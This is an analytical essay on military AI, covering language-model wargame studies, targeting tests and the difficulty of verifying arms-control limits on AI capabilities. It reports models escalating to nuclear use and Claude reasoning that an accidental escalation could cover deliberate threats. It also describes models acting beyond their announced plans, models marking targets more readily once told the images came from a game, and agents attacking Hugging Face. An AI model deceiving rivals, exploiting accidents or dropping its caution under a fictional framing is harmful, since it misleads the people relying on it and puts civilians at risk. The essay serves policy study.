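Researchers have also studied escalation by putting language models in charge of imaginary states. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Those models are long out of date. Payne, a researcher at King's College London, ran his own experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

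Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which did not have to match their action. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

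Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, accidents turned a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign by GPT-5.2 into full attacks that it had not chosen, although it had already escalated close to that level. GPT-5.2 had described its campaign as "strictly limited to military targets", but its opponent could not have known this from the attack itself.

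Models sometimes tried to exploit their accidents instead of explaining them. In one game, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent did not know the escalation was accidental.

The models also generally tended to escalate. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. But Payne's six games between each pair of models used different scenarios, so they do not show how much a model's behaviour would vary if it faced the same crisis again.

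Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, measured that variation directly. He wrote 640 versions of five crises, with seven factors, such as the chance of victory and the expected deaths, set to either high or low. He gave each version 100 times to GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated model, which had to score its willingness to invade from 0 to 100.

The average score was 35. High domestic support raised it by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23, while each cost, such as military deaths or international condemnation, lowered it by 6 to 9. The scenario and the seven factors account for 77 percent of the variation in scores. Differences between runs of the same text can therefore account for at most the other 23 percent, which corresponds to a typical spread (standard deviation) of

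21.8 × √0.23 ≈ 10 points

where 21.8 is the standard deviation of all the scores. The spread grew by about two points when victory was likely and by nearly two when domestic support was high, so the model was least consistent where it was most inclined to invade. A spread of ten points makes little difference to an average score of 10. If a planner treated 50 as the threshold for recommending war, it could reverse the advice in a close case.

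Chupilkin's results show both a tendency and some inconsistency, and the tendency is larger. The choice of model mattered more than either. In the scenario about spheres of influence, GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 33, while those of GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, averaged 2.

The results of these simulations may not apply to real command. Payne's instructions gave the leaders personalities, including an unpredictable one, so a model may have been acting out its assigned role. Every game also ended with a winner, which gave players little reason to make concessions. In a real government, a model would more likely advise people who could ignore it, and several of them would have to agree before anyone launched a missile.

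But the game format probably doesn't fully explain the aggression. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US-China crisis to models and to national security experts. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and readily changed their behaviour when the researchers described the situation differently.

### Targeting tests

In November 2026 Vals, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published tests of how current models pick out military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that the researchers gave 14 models about 200 drone views of a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine, real drone footage, and satellite images of the Iranian town of Minab. A wall there has for years separated a primary school from the military compound next to it. On February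 28 an American strike hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The tests do not show that any of these models played a part in that strike.

Vals asked the models to mark military targets in the satellite images. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Vals counted the school as marked if a model drew a box over the building or placed a point inside its outline. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, and in 23 of 32 when the researchers said the images came from a video game. OpenAI's three models never marked the school in ordinary trials, but did so in 28, 41 and 34 percent of trials when told it was a game.

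This is evidence of a tendency in Claude. The difference between 22 and 23 is not meaningful, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 84 percent. OpenAI's models were inconsistent, since their answers depended on the story even though the picture stayed the same. If each of them also had 32 ordinary trials, a tester could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that it would mark the school less than 9 percent of the time, but that limit did not hold once someone mentioned a game.

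A score of zero may also reflect refusal rather than better recognition, since a model that refuses to mark anything will not mark a school. Albeu reports that GPT-6 Astra's cooperation rate in the drone scenes rose from 6 to 92 percent when the researchers called the exercise a game.

Anthropic replied that the tests assess image recognition, not Claude's competence in a real military operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. Vals also tested commercial models, which may differ from the versions companies supply to the military. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the models usually refused when researchers asked them to decide on a strike directly. General models are also slow for guiding a drone in flight. The Pentagon does not currently use frontier models directly in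 autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, cited in 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*.

A more likely cause of an accident is that staff use such a model to sort satellite images and nobody checks its list carefully. The risk of escalation would then depend partly on the victims' nationality. Striking a wrongly marked building would add to the suffering in a country already at war, and if the building were an embassy, the strike could also draw in another government.

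### Promises that depend on a machine

To deter a rival, a government has to make a threat and a promise: it will strike if the rival attacks, and it will not strike otherwise. Suppose again that B would gain 10 from seizing an island and that A's weapon would do 100 in damage. B will stay away if

100 × (p_seize − p_stay) > 10

where p_seize is the chance that the weapon strikes B after it seizes the island and p_stay is the chance that it strikes even if B stays away. If these are 90 and 5 percent, staying away saves B an expected 85, and it will not seize the island. If the weapon is so error-prone that p_stay is 85 percent, staying away saves B only 5, which is less than the island is worth. B then has no reason to hold back, and good reason to destroy the weapon first.

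An owner that cannot predict how its weapon will behave does not know p_stay. A may therefore sincerely promise restraint without knowing whether its weapon will act as promised, and B knows this.

Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggests that rivals may find nuclear threats more believable when automated systems back them, because people have less control. A president might lose the nerve to retaliate, but a machine that nobody can stop would still do so. The same lack of control makes a promise of restraint harder to believe. A simple tripwire that engineers have tested thousands of times could support both the threat and the promise, but a system whose owner cannot predict its behaviour may support the threat while weakening the promise.

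Payne's games show how a model could mislead a rival on its government's behalf. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, which included the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. A foreign ministry that passed on such a model's stated plans would be making promises it could not keep, even if all its diplomats were honest.

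A government can avoid some of this by promising only what it can physically guarantee. State A cannot be sure what its drones' guidance model will do near a foreign patrol aircraft. But if it keeps the drones farther from the disputed island than they can fly, it can honestly promise that none will reach the island.

### Accidents that states have absorbed

Most military accidents between rivals do not lead to war. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and they had fought several wars, but Pakistan did not retaliate. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction. Months later it dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedure, so its first explanation was at best incomplete.

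The missile carried no warhead, though, and killed nobody, and the two countries were not in a crisis. The historical record is also too short to rule out a substantial risk. Even if rivals had had 20 comparable accidents without a war, and the accidents were independent, the chance of war per accident could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. More autonomous weapons could mean more accidents. If each accident had a 1 percent chance of leading to war, ten would carry a total risk of about 10 percent, and a hundred about 63 percent.

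People are unpredictable too. The F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery and the analyst who passed on information the chatbot had made up were both human. In one respect a model is easier to assess than a person, because a ministry can put a model, but not a president, through the same crisis a hundred times and count how often it gives each answer.

However, copies of a model share its faults. A thousand interceptors with the same seeker might all make the same error in the same minute, which a thousand officers are unlikely to do. If state B lost one patrol aircraft, it might suspect an accident, but losing twenty at once would look like a planned attack, and state A would have trouble persuading it otherwise.

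Uncertainty about a weapon's behaviour can even help prevent a war. B's leaders can accept that a machine malfunctioned and avoid a fight without looking weak, and A can apologise without admitting aggression. A malfunction is a more believable explanation if everyone knows that such weapons go wrong. If the chance of a malfunction in the crisis above were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, B would put the probability of a deliberate attack at about 50 percent rather than 98 percent.

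But A could then also attack on purpose and blame the machine, so B would find the excuse less convincing each time A used it. The excuse also works better for small incidents. B might accept an apology and compensation for one patrol aircraft. If an interceptor malfunction had destroyed most of one of its air bases, B could not leave its remaining forces exposed to another malfunction, even if it fully believed A's explanation.

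## Verifying capabilities the owner does not know

The last step of the argument is that arms control cannot be verified if a state does not know what its own weapons can do. Verification has mostly depended on counting. Each party declares how many missiles or launchers of a given type it has, and the other side checks the figures with satellites, inspections or both. The checks do not have to catch every violation. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that a party should be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

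Verifying a declaration can be difficult even when the declaring party knows the truth. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the two looked identical from outside but had different warheads, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. The Soviet Union knew which missile was which, but a state that declares what its AI model can do may not know the answer itself.

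### A false declaration from an honest party

The problem takes five steps.

1. A limit on capability works only if each party declares that its systems are within the limit.
2. To declare accurately, a party has to know what its systems can do.
3. The owner of an AI system may not know this, because tests show only the minimum it can do.
4. An honest party can therefore make a false declaration.
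5. An inspector who discovers the error cannot tell whether the party was surprised or lied.

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will keep a model that can take over a standard test network in more than 20 percent of attempts. A gives its model 60 attempts, and three succeed. A can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate with the tools used in the test is below 13 percent, so it declares the model within the limit. Over the next six months, A's engineers do not retrain the model, but they connect it to a new program that searches software for flaws. B's inspectors then repeat the test with the new program attached, and 24 of 60 attempts succeed.

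A's declaration was true when A made it, but a later change, which A's engineers may have thought too small to report, made it false. B has to interpret the result. In an illustration with invented numbers, a wrong declaration about a model gives B much less information than a wrong declaration about missiles.

| | Number of missiles | Capability of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a party cheats | 10% | 10% |
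| Chance that inspectors catch a cheater | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that inspectors find an honest declaration to be wrong | 1% | 30% |
| Probability that a wrong declaration means cheating | 91% | 25% |

If B punishes every wrong declaration about a model, three out of four punishments fall on an honest party, but if B excuses them all, a cheater can always claim it did not know what the model could do.

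Test records could show whether A had seen a result like 24 out of 60 before it signed. But a rule that punishes only deliberate violations gives A a reason to limit its testing. A could stop at a small computing budget and truly not know what its model can do. The agreement would therefore have to specify how hard each party must try to bring out a model's abilities, and require a new test whenever the tools change.

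A can also make a weaker declaration that stays true. OpenAI did this when it said it "cannot rule out" a critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. A could declare that its model succeeded in three of 60 attempts with stated tools, and let B judge what other tools might add. B would learn less than it wanted but could not later accuse A of lying.

### What states could limit instead

The first premise applies only to limits on capability, and states can limit other things. A proxy is something observable that states monitor instead of capability.

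| What the agreement limits | What the other side can observe | Does the owner know it? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Data centres, chips, electricity use | Yes, from its own records | The same computing power buys more capability each year |
| Number and type of platforms | Size, payload and numbers, unless hidden | Yes | Better software makes the same number stronger |
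| Permitted uses | Behaviour in the open, but little inside a command post | It knows its orders, but not always what the weapon will do | Accidents look like violations |
| Human authorisation | The firing circuit, during an inspection | Yes | An update after the inspection, or an operator who approves everything |
| Test procedures | Records, or the test itself if inspectors attend | Yes, it knows which tests it ran | The tests may miss what the model can do |

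In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but that states could ban or limit some uses if the limits are clear and each side can check the other's compliance. They think limits on physical characteristics are promising, because a weapon with AI can look exactly like one without it. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, although the real worry was nuclear warheads, because inspectors could see the missiles more easily.

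An owner can count its drones without knowing how good they are, so counting could verify a ban on them. But such a ban would also remove weapons nobody objected to, and an army that relies on small drones every day would probably refuse it. A limit on numbers would be less restrictive, but engineers could double the damage that 1,000 permitted drones do without adding one. Counting does not work for cyber tools because they have no platform to count.

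Limits on use depend more on the owner's knowledge of its own weapons. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany both tried to avoid bombing each other's cities. Lamberth and Scharre recount that this restraint collapsed after German bombers went off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A government that intends to keep a rule cannot be sure of doing so if its weapons may cause an accidental violation.

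Some uses of AI are also hard to observe from outside. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Each government can find out whether it has kept that promise, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably could not observe whether it has.

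Mittelsteadt's method would let inspectors check for human authorisation without reading all of a weapon's software. They would read only the relevant parts, which he calls verification zones. The rest would stay secret in quarantine zones, which inspectors would assume contain AI. In the hypothetical interceptors, the seeker would be in a quarantine zone and the firing circuit in a verification zone. Inspectors would trace every command that can reach the firing circuit. If all of them come from a radio receiver that needs an operator's code, a person has to authorise each shot. If any can come from the seeker, inspectors must assume that AI can fire the weapon.

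This check works even if nobody, including the owner, understands how the seeker recognises a drone. But the owner could change the software once the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until somebody solves this problem. Mittelsteadt suggests that engineers investigate further the use of digital fingerprints, or of a device that detects unfamiliar code from the faint radiation electronics give off as they run. Continuous monitoring could also backfire, since an innocent update just before a war might set off an alarm.

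An operator's authorisation can become a formality, as it largely was for the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. Jamming would also disable an interceptor that waits for an operator's code, which gives armies a strong reason to reject this limit even though it is the easiest for inspectors to check.

An agreement on test procedures would require each party to run certain tests, with certain tools and a certain computing budget, before it fields a model and after it changes one. A party always knows whether it has done this. In the cyber example, A would have broken the agreement by adding the flaw-finding program without testing again, whatever the result. But a party can comply fully and still own a model that can do far more than the tests revealed.

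Uncertainty about a new weapon can also affect whether states want to limit it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that governments unsure of a technology's military value often keep the option to use it. Before the First World War, nobody knew how useful poison gas would be, and the ban at the time covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters. But states find it easier to give up a weapon that their forces do not yet rely on, as they did with blinding lasers. Lamberth and Scharre say agreements tend to succeed when the weapon is not especially valuable, which is a bad sign for AI.

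### Why computing power drifts away from capability

Many proposals concentrate on computing power, because a state cannot easily hide a very large data centre and would know what it ran there. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint office would compare them with inventories of chips. The parties could keep building larger models as long as they warned each other first.

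An honest party could easily make correct declarations under such an agreement, but after a few years they might no longer cover every training run that could produce a dangerous ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. Suppose that a dangerous ability needs exactly the amount of computing at which declarations begin, and that training methods improve at the same pace. After two and a half years, a run a tenth of that size would be enough, and after five years, a hundredth. Language models may improve faster or slower. The parties could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to watch more and more ordinary data centres.

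New tools or more computing time can also make a model more capable after training. In the cyber example, the success rate of A's model rose from about 5 to 40 percent over six months in which A trained nothing, so an agreement on training runs would have given B no warning. A state can also skip training by copying somebody else's model. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA language model, but it leaked onto a public message board.

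Daley accepts that computing power is only a temporary proxy, useful because a large training run is visible before anyone can use the finished model. Fujimoto and Benz suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that it might work better for military systems than for general ones, since computing power may track specific dangers more closely there. The interceptors in the invented example give some reason to doubt this, because their hit rate halved when the enemy heated its decoys, and no one could have learned that from records of their training.

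### What inspectors learn besides

If B's inspectors examine A's interceptors to confirm how well they work, they may also see that the seekers identify targets by engine heat. B can then fit heaters to its decoys. Inspectors need transparency to check that the other side complies, but the same transparency may reveal weaknesses that the inspecting side can exploit in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Lamberth and Scharre quote, consider this trade-off an important obstacle to arms control.

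Trained systems make the trade-off worse for the state being inspected. A missile's owner has a fair idea of what an inspector will learn from it. But State A may not know that its seekers rely on heat, so it cannot tell in advance what an inspection would reveal.

How bad the trade-off is depends on what is being inspected. Daley reports that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large and immobile and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres in between, because they are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

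Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make agreement harder, because software that finds more violations in the same data also finds more secrets. Suppose A sends B regular reports on its data centres. B wants a 90 percent chance of catching a hidden training run each year, and A will accept losing at most 20 units of secrets.

| | Older analysis | Better analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one report exposes a hidden run | 20% | 35% |
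| Secrets lost with each report | 1 unit | 4 units |
| Reports B needs each year | 11 | 6 |
| Reports A will accept each year | 20 | 5 |

With the older software, any number of reports from 11 to 20 suits both sides. With the better software, B needs only six, but A will not send more than five, so there is no deal. If A had lost two units per report with the better software instead of four, it would have accepted up to ten, and a deal would still have been possible. The outcome depends on whether software improves faster at detecting cheating or at discovering secrets.

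Daley thinks these difficulties make each other worse. State A fears spying and restricts its data. State B becomes less certain, and its politicians who dislike the agreement cite the uncertainty to demand more access, which makes A more afraid. He proposes designing the reports to show whether A is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and letting A check what B collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

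The argument is a persuasive warning, but it is a theory about agreements that do not exist yet, and nobody has measured how much such reports would reveal. Daley's own history includes a case where better technical knowledge helped. A group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their ideas later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

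### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

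An engineer could have calculated what each number of inspections would achieve. Suppose seismographs record 20 suspicious events in a year and inspectors pick at random which ones to investigate.

| Secret tests among the 20 events | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

The table does not show whether 60 percent is enough. By Nitze's standard, that depends on what a cheater could gain from five secret tests and whether the other side could catch up in time. Daley therefore calls three and seven political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The technical facts limited what anyone could reasonably claim but left plenty of room for disagreement. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this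 would be easy, while supporters stressed how difficult it was.

Negotiators on AI would have the same argument about the cyber model. If A's declaration rests on 60 attempts, someone in B will ask for 600, and someone else will point out that a better prompt could reveal a capability that both sets of attempts missed. No number of attempts will remove the doubt, so the governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Speed matters more than it did for nuclear tests, because a state can copy a finished model very quickly. Daley notes that inspectors who find an undeclared run only afterwards provide information but not a warning.

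### Would China cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think verification is almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They expect any agreement to bind only the United States, because American courts and institutions would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China ignored it. They also argue that China is behind in several areas and would welcome anything that slowed its rival.

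If honest parties are often wrong when they declare what their own models can do, a party caught cheating has a believable excuse, which strengthens Dodge and Hochberg's case. They add that past treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons those treaties covered, while a less scrupulous party kept experimenting. A ban on testing certain AI weapons could likewise leave a state that obeyed it knowing less about both its own capabilities and its rival's.

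The article's historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Its first example is Germany's rearmament in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, but it acknowledges that other governments knew about this and lacked the will to respond, which better verification would not have changed. It also recommends strict export controls on advanced chips, shortly after declaring that computing power cannot be inspected or capped. These positions are compatible if imperfect controls are still worth having, but then imperfect verification might be worth having too. A footnote discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the middle section, which contains the case against verification. Readers should perhaps check that section's facts with extra care, though its authorship does not make the reasoning wrong.

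Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, agree that the tools are missing and conclude that AI researchers should build them. They write that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They want agreed definitions of the abilities to ban, ways to inspect parts of a model without exposing the rest, and tamper-resistant monitoring of the computing that militaries use.

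They go too far in claiming that no arms control agreement would be enforceable if militaries deployed today's models. A treaty limiting warheads would still work, whatever software advised the president, because inspectors would be counting warheads. The claim is much stronger for agreements about how a model will behave. They have identified work that has to come before a treaty of that kind. This work would also help owners, because a method that can convince a rival of what a model will do would also inform the government that owns it.

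### Hotlines, notices and joint tests

A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or notice of tests, lowers suspicion without limiting any weapon. Under most of these measures, the owner reports what has happened, which is easier than saying what its weapon can do. But an owner can report only what it has noticed, so a hotline would not have helped OpenAI in the week before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

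A duty to report surprises would also help distinguish cheating from honest error when a declaration is false. In the earlier example, 25 percent of false declarations about a model were due to cheating. Suppose honest parties discover and report 70 percent of their surprises before an inspection, while cheats confess 5 percent of the time. If A reports the problem to B before an inspection, the probability that A cheated falls to about 2 percent. If A stays silent and inspectors find the problem, it rises to about 51 percent. The gap would shrink as cheats learned to confess just before an inspection, so the agreement would need a short reporting deadline and some inspections without notice.

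States could also test monitoring systems together before they agree on any limits. Daley proposes short rounds of trials to find out what these systems can detect, how much information they leak and how quickly they give warning. The trials could begin in parallel or unofficially, and governments could run them without giving each other their best military models.

The United States and China have begun work on a hotline. According to the Los Angeles Times, they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 alarmed both governments enough to revive the idea.

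On September 25, 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date or explained which incidents would justify a call or what information the two sides would share.

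Those details determine how useful the channel will be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree how serious one must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, but a caller may not know which has happened.

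Progress since then has been slow but visible. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries had launched the dialogue and were setting up the channel, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for evaluating advanced models before release, which would be a modest start on common test methods. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel on November 12 as still in development. The two sides had planned another exchange for November, but no public report seems to confirm that it took place.

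Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he thought talking could still build some confidence. A channel that officials have used for a minor incident would also be easier to trust during a serious one.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The main worry in these talks is harm to civilians, and an owner's ability to predict what a weapon will do is central to that worry. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that armies may struggle to obey the laws of war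 if they cannot predict and limit what such weapons do.

A group of government experts has drafted rules to address this worry. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also test such weapons, including in realistic simulations, to understand what they can and cannot do. A weapon should not be able to change the main terms of its mission by itself, including through learning during use, and changes that significantly affect how it chooses targets should lead to a new review.

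Under this rule, a state may not use a weapon if it does not know what the weapon will do. States do not have to declare capabilities or measure them against a threshold, so an honest state cannot make a false declaration. But there are no inspectors. Each state would judge for itself whether it could anticipate the weapon's effects, and a state that overrated its understanding would break the rule without realising it.

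An owner can satisfy the rule without predicting every decision its weapons make. The owner of the hypothetical interceptors could not have predicted which of them would chase a heated decoy, but if a timer and a boundary kept them over an empty stretch of sea, it could still anticipate that they would all come down there. The owner might not satisfy the rule if the same interceptors flew over a busy shipping lane, because it would also need to know how often their seekers misidentify a civilian helicopter as a drone.

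It is unclear how much of the December wording survived. In August, the ICRC (2026) defended a later draft's prohibitions and urged states not to narrow its definition of these weapons. The experts adopted a final report on September 4, but it was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement. According to an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the group's chair said the agreement requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

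States also disagree about what the agreed words mean. Russia said that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

The review conference in Geneva ended early on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the ICRC considered it a missed opportunity and repeated its demand for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

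About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some of the countries with the most to learn about how such weapons behave are therefore among the least willing to accept a legal duty to find out. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.
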